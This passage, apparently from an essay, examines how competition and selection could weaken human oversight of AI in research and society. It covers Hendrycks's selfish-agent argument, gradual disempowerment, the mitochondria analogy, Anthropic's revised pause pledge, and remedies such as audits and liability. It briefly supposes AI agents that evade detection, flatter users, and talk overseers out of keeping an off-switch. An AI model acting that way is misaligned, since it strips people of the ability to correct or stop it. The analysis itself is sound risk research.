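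Careful laboratories could benefit from boundaries in a similar way if they kept the advantages of reliable results to themselves. But scientists publish their results, so a careless laboratory can immediately build on a careful one's findings.

### Agents that escape correction

Hendrycks's main argument is more alarming because it applies selection to the AI agents themselves. He argues that they will meet Lewontin's conditions, since companies will use many different agents, developers will build new ones from old ones or imitate their rivals' agents, and the more useful ones will spread. He also argues that the agents that spread best will tend to be selfish. An agent that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one that must never break it, so it will sometimes do better. Some agents would also persuade their overseers that an easily accessible off-switch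 is a needless liability.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" very broadly, for behaviour that spreads an agent's information at the expense of others, with or without intent. He applies it to AI that automates a task and leaves somebody jobless. By that standard, a power loom that sold well and put weavers out of work was also selfish. This broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish agents will spread, but it also makes their selfishness weaker evidence that they will resist correction.

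In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), an economist responded by asking for a formal model, because the conclusion is so extreme and such models are common in evolutionary biology and economics. Other critics doubt that the right kind of selection is taking place. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich recount Zador and LeCun's earlier reassurance that AI systems have no drive to dominate because natural selection didn't produce them. Hendrycks's argument, if correct, would undermine this reassurance.

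Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) replies that people plan which AI systems to develop, so even a ruthless market needn't favour selfish ones, though it also raises concerns about AI that reproduces without supervision. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes Eric Drexler's point that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures. A deployed model therefore doesn't leave more descendants by deceiving somebody.

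These replies are convincing about agents that scheme for their own survival, but less so about agents that people like too much. People can only plan around what they notice, and Hendrycks notes that a product can also spread by merely appearing useful. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and initial evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A training procedure that produces agreeable agents that rarely interrupt users could win customers and weaken correction, even if no agent has a stake in the outcome.

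### When institutions need fewer people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that could happen without selfish agents or a sudden takeover. People steer institutions explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the institutions depend on their work. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so the economy could hardly function without people. If AI did the work, this dependence would fade. The explicit means would weaken too, since people without wages could buy less and strikers would have little leverage. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which are less responsive to their citizens because they rely less on taxes.

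They mention that a similar argument could apply to research, but they concentrate on the economy, culture and states. In a laboratory, the argument might start with a professor who needs three postdocs to run analyses. She can't easily ignore them if they all think a result is wrong, because they can refuse to continue. If agents run the analyses and only one postdoc remains, that postdoc can still object, but the work continues anyway, so the laboratory has lost a means of correction that was probably never in its oversight plan.

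Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to invest less in skills that AI may soon replace. In research, this would leave fewer people trained to notice errors.

Journals, funders and governments could require human checks even if laboratories would rather not have them. Kulveit answers a general version of this objection in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*. He grants that people can reasonably hope the state will regulate the economy or culture will influence the state, but argues that a declining need for people affects all three at once. Relying on one to repair another also puts more strain on the one doing the repair. This seems right about journals, which are short of reviewers and so have an obvious reason to use AI ones. But institutions may weaken at different rates, and a funder that changes slowly could still impose a rule on laboratories that change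 quickly.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that cultures have had to keep people economically productive, and that they would no longer have to if AI made human labour obsolete. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters less for laboratories, because agents can already produce analyses faster than people can read them.

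### People in the mitochondrion's place

Rainey argues that people would lose autonomy altogether if selection came to act on composites of people and AI. This claim is stronger than the four premises, which concern how much people check. His evidence is that the parts lost autonomy in every known transition in individuality. For example, genes in a chromosome no longer copy themselves independently, and cells in an animal no longer reproduce freely.

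Rainey's comparison of people to mitochondria draws on the origin of the complex cell from two microbes. An archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and a bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. He expects control to go to whichever part is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and information. Selection acting on the combined entity does not depend on where its parts came from, so having invented AI would not protect people.

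His co-author Michael Hochberg is calmer about such a change, calling it neither anomalous "nor necessarily threatening" in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025). He says many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. The announcement describes one possible future in which people provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the informational hub. The outcome would depend more on how governments and institutions shape the relationship than on the technology.

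Hochberg may be right about the whole, but a stable whole isn't necessarily good for its parts. This matters more for people than for mitochondria, which lost genes but had no plans for the loss to frustrate. A composite in which people supplied the money and the tissue samples but couldn't stop the work might be stable and productive and still make mistakes that nobody could correct.

The analogy also leaves out foresight. The ancestors of mitochondria couldn't foresee what was coming or agree to prevent it, whereas people can learn of the risk from Rainey's paper. The scaffolds in his scenarios are laws and business practices, which people make and can change. This difference is serious, but foresight helps only if people can act together. Fishing crews, for example, may all know that the fish are running out, yet each crew still earns more by continuing to fish.

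Changing the rules also works only while people still have the skills that human checks require. A laboratory can restore a human check this year because somebody still remembers how to do the analysis by hand. Once nobody does, the laboratory can still require a person's approval, but that person won't know enough to judge the analysis. The power to change the rules is therefore most useful early, when the danger looks most speculative.

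### Anthropic's changed pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy for managing the risks of more capable models. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would be less able to do safety research.

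This is good evidence for the cost premise, since Anthropic gave competition as a reason for weakening a promise to stop. It is weaker evidence for selection, because Anthropic hadn't lost out to a rival that refused to pause, and no new company inherited the policy. Anthropic foresaw a disadvantage and weakened its commitment in advance, which mitochondria, lacking foresight, could not have done.

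Anthropic kept the power to stop its systems and changed only the conditions under which it promises to do so. OpenAI stopped some of its training later that year, but only for days or weeks. A year-long pause would be a much better test.

### Changing what competition rewards

The condition *sb* > *k* shows how several remedies could work. With the invented figures from the first example:

| Conditions | Return to the laboratory | Cost to the laboratory | Does checking pay? |
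|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 15 | 20 | No |
| Funders give credit worth 10 for careful checks | 25 | 20 | Yes |
| An outside fund pays three quarters of the cost | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Liability and audits make the laboratory bear half of the harm | 25 | 20 | Yes |

**Rewards for replication** target the reward premise by giving credit for something other than new findings. They failed in Smaldino and McElreath's model because careless replications earned as much credit as careful ones. A funder would have to reward careful work, for example by planting errors in some of the material and paying replicators for each one they find. This would still favour people who are good at finding the kinds of error that funders think to plant.

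Separately funded checking undercuts the premise that checking is costly for the laboratory, because the laboratory no longer pays for it. Reproducing a paper costs little compared with most research grants. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an AI system's output should approve it, and an outside checker meets this condition. But if laboratories choose their own checkers, lenient ones will get more work. Selection would then weaken the checkers instead of the laboratories, so the funder should assign the checkers.

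**Liability** targets the delay premise by making a group pay for harm to others. In the example, the laboratory needs another 5 units of benefit to have a reason to check. If others trace only one faulty project in ten back to it, the penalty must be 50 units to close that gap. Penalties that large could deter people from difficult research. They might also fail to protect rigour, as they did in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

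Audits make discovery earlier and more likely. If they expose half of all faulty projects, a penalty of 10 units is enough. Mitchell and colleagues note that audits keep working when an overseer is tired, because they don't depend on her judgment at the moment of approval. They also warn that measuring overseers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop working once people aim for it. For example, a reviewer who knows that auditors look at her approval times can wait before clicking.

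**Limits on copying workflows** target the inheritance premise. They slow the spread of careful workflows as well as careless ones, and they don't stop a laboratory from choosing to drop its checks. Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and training a greater variety of specialised models. Strict boundaries would harm research, because outsiders can't check a workflow they can't see. A licence that let anyone copy a workflow as long as they kept its checking steps might work better. Journals could enforce this by asking for the logs.

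Agreements between competitors don't make checking less work, but they remove the disadvantage of doing it, because rivals must check too. Hendrycks accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition his argument depends on. Han and colleagues mention smaller steps, such as safety tests shared by several companies, joint searches for weaknesses, and a proposed Windfall Clause for sharing extraordinary profits from AI more broadly. They leave open when such schemes would reduce competitive pressure in practice.

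How hard it is to reach an agreement depends on what a company gains by breaking it. Suppose two developers each get 3 if both pause and 2 if neither does. A developer that pauses alone gets 0, and one that continues alone gets 2.5. If a developer thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is the better choice when

3*p* > 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means *p* > 0.8. Both developers would like to pause together, but each has to be at least 80% confident in the other. This fits Anthropic's stated reason quite well. If continuing alone is worth 4 instead of 2.5, pausing is the worse choice whatever the rival does, and an agreement needs penalties.

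A developer with a large lead loses less by pausing alone. If a lone pause is worth 1.8 instead of 0, and continuing alone is still worth 2.5, the developer needs only 29% confidence that its rival will pause too for pausing to be worthwhile. This may be why Anthropic's new policy treats a significant lead differently.

Developers could gain that confidence by verifying what their rivals do. Journals could fairly easily verify an agreement to rerun authors' code, because anyone can see whether a journal publishes the code and the result of the rerun. But an AI developer would have to prove to its rivals that it had stopped a training run in a data centre they can't enter. Outside evaluators could help if companies gave them enough access.
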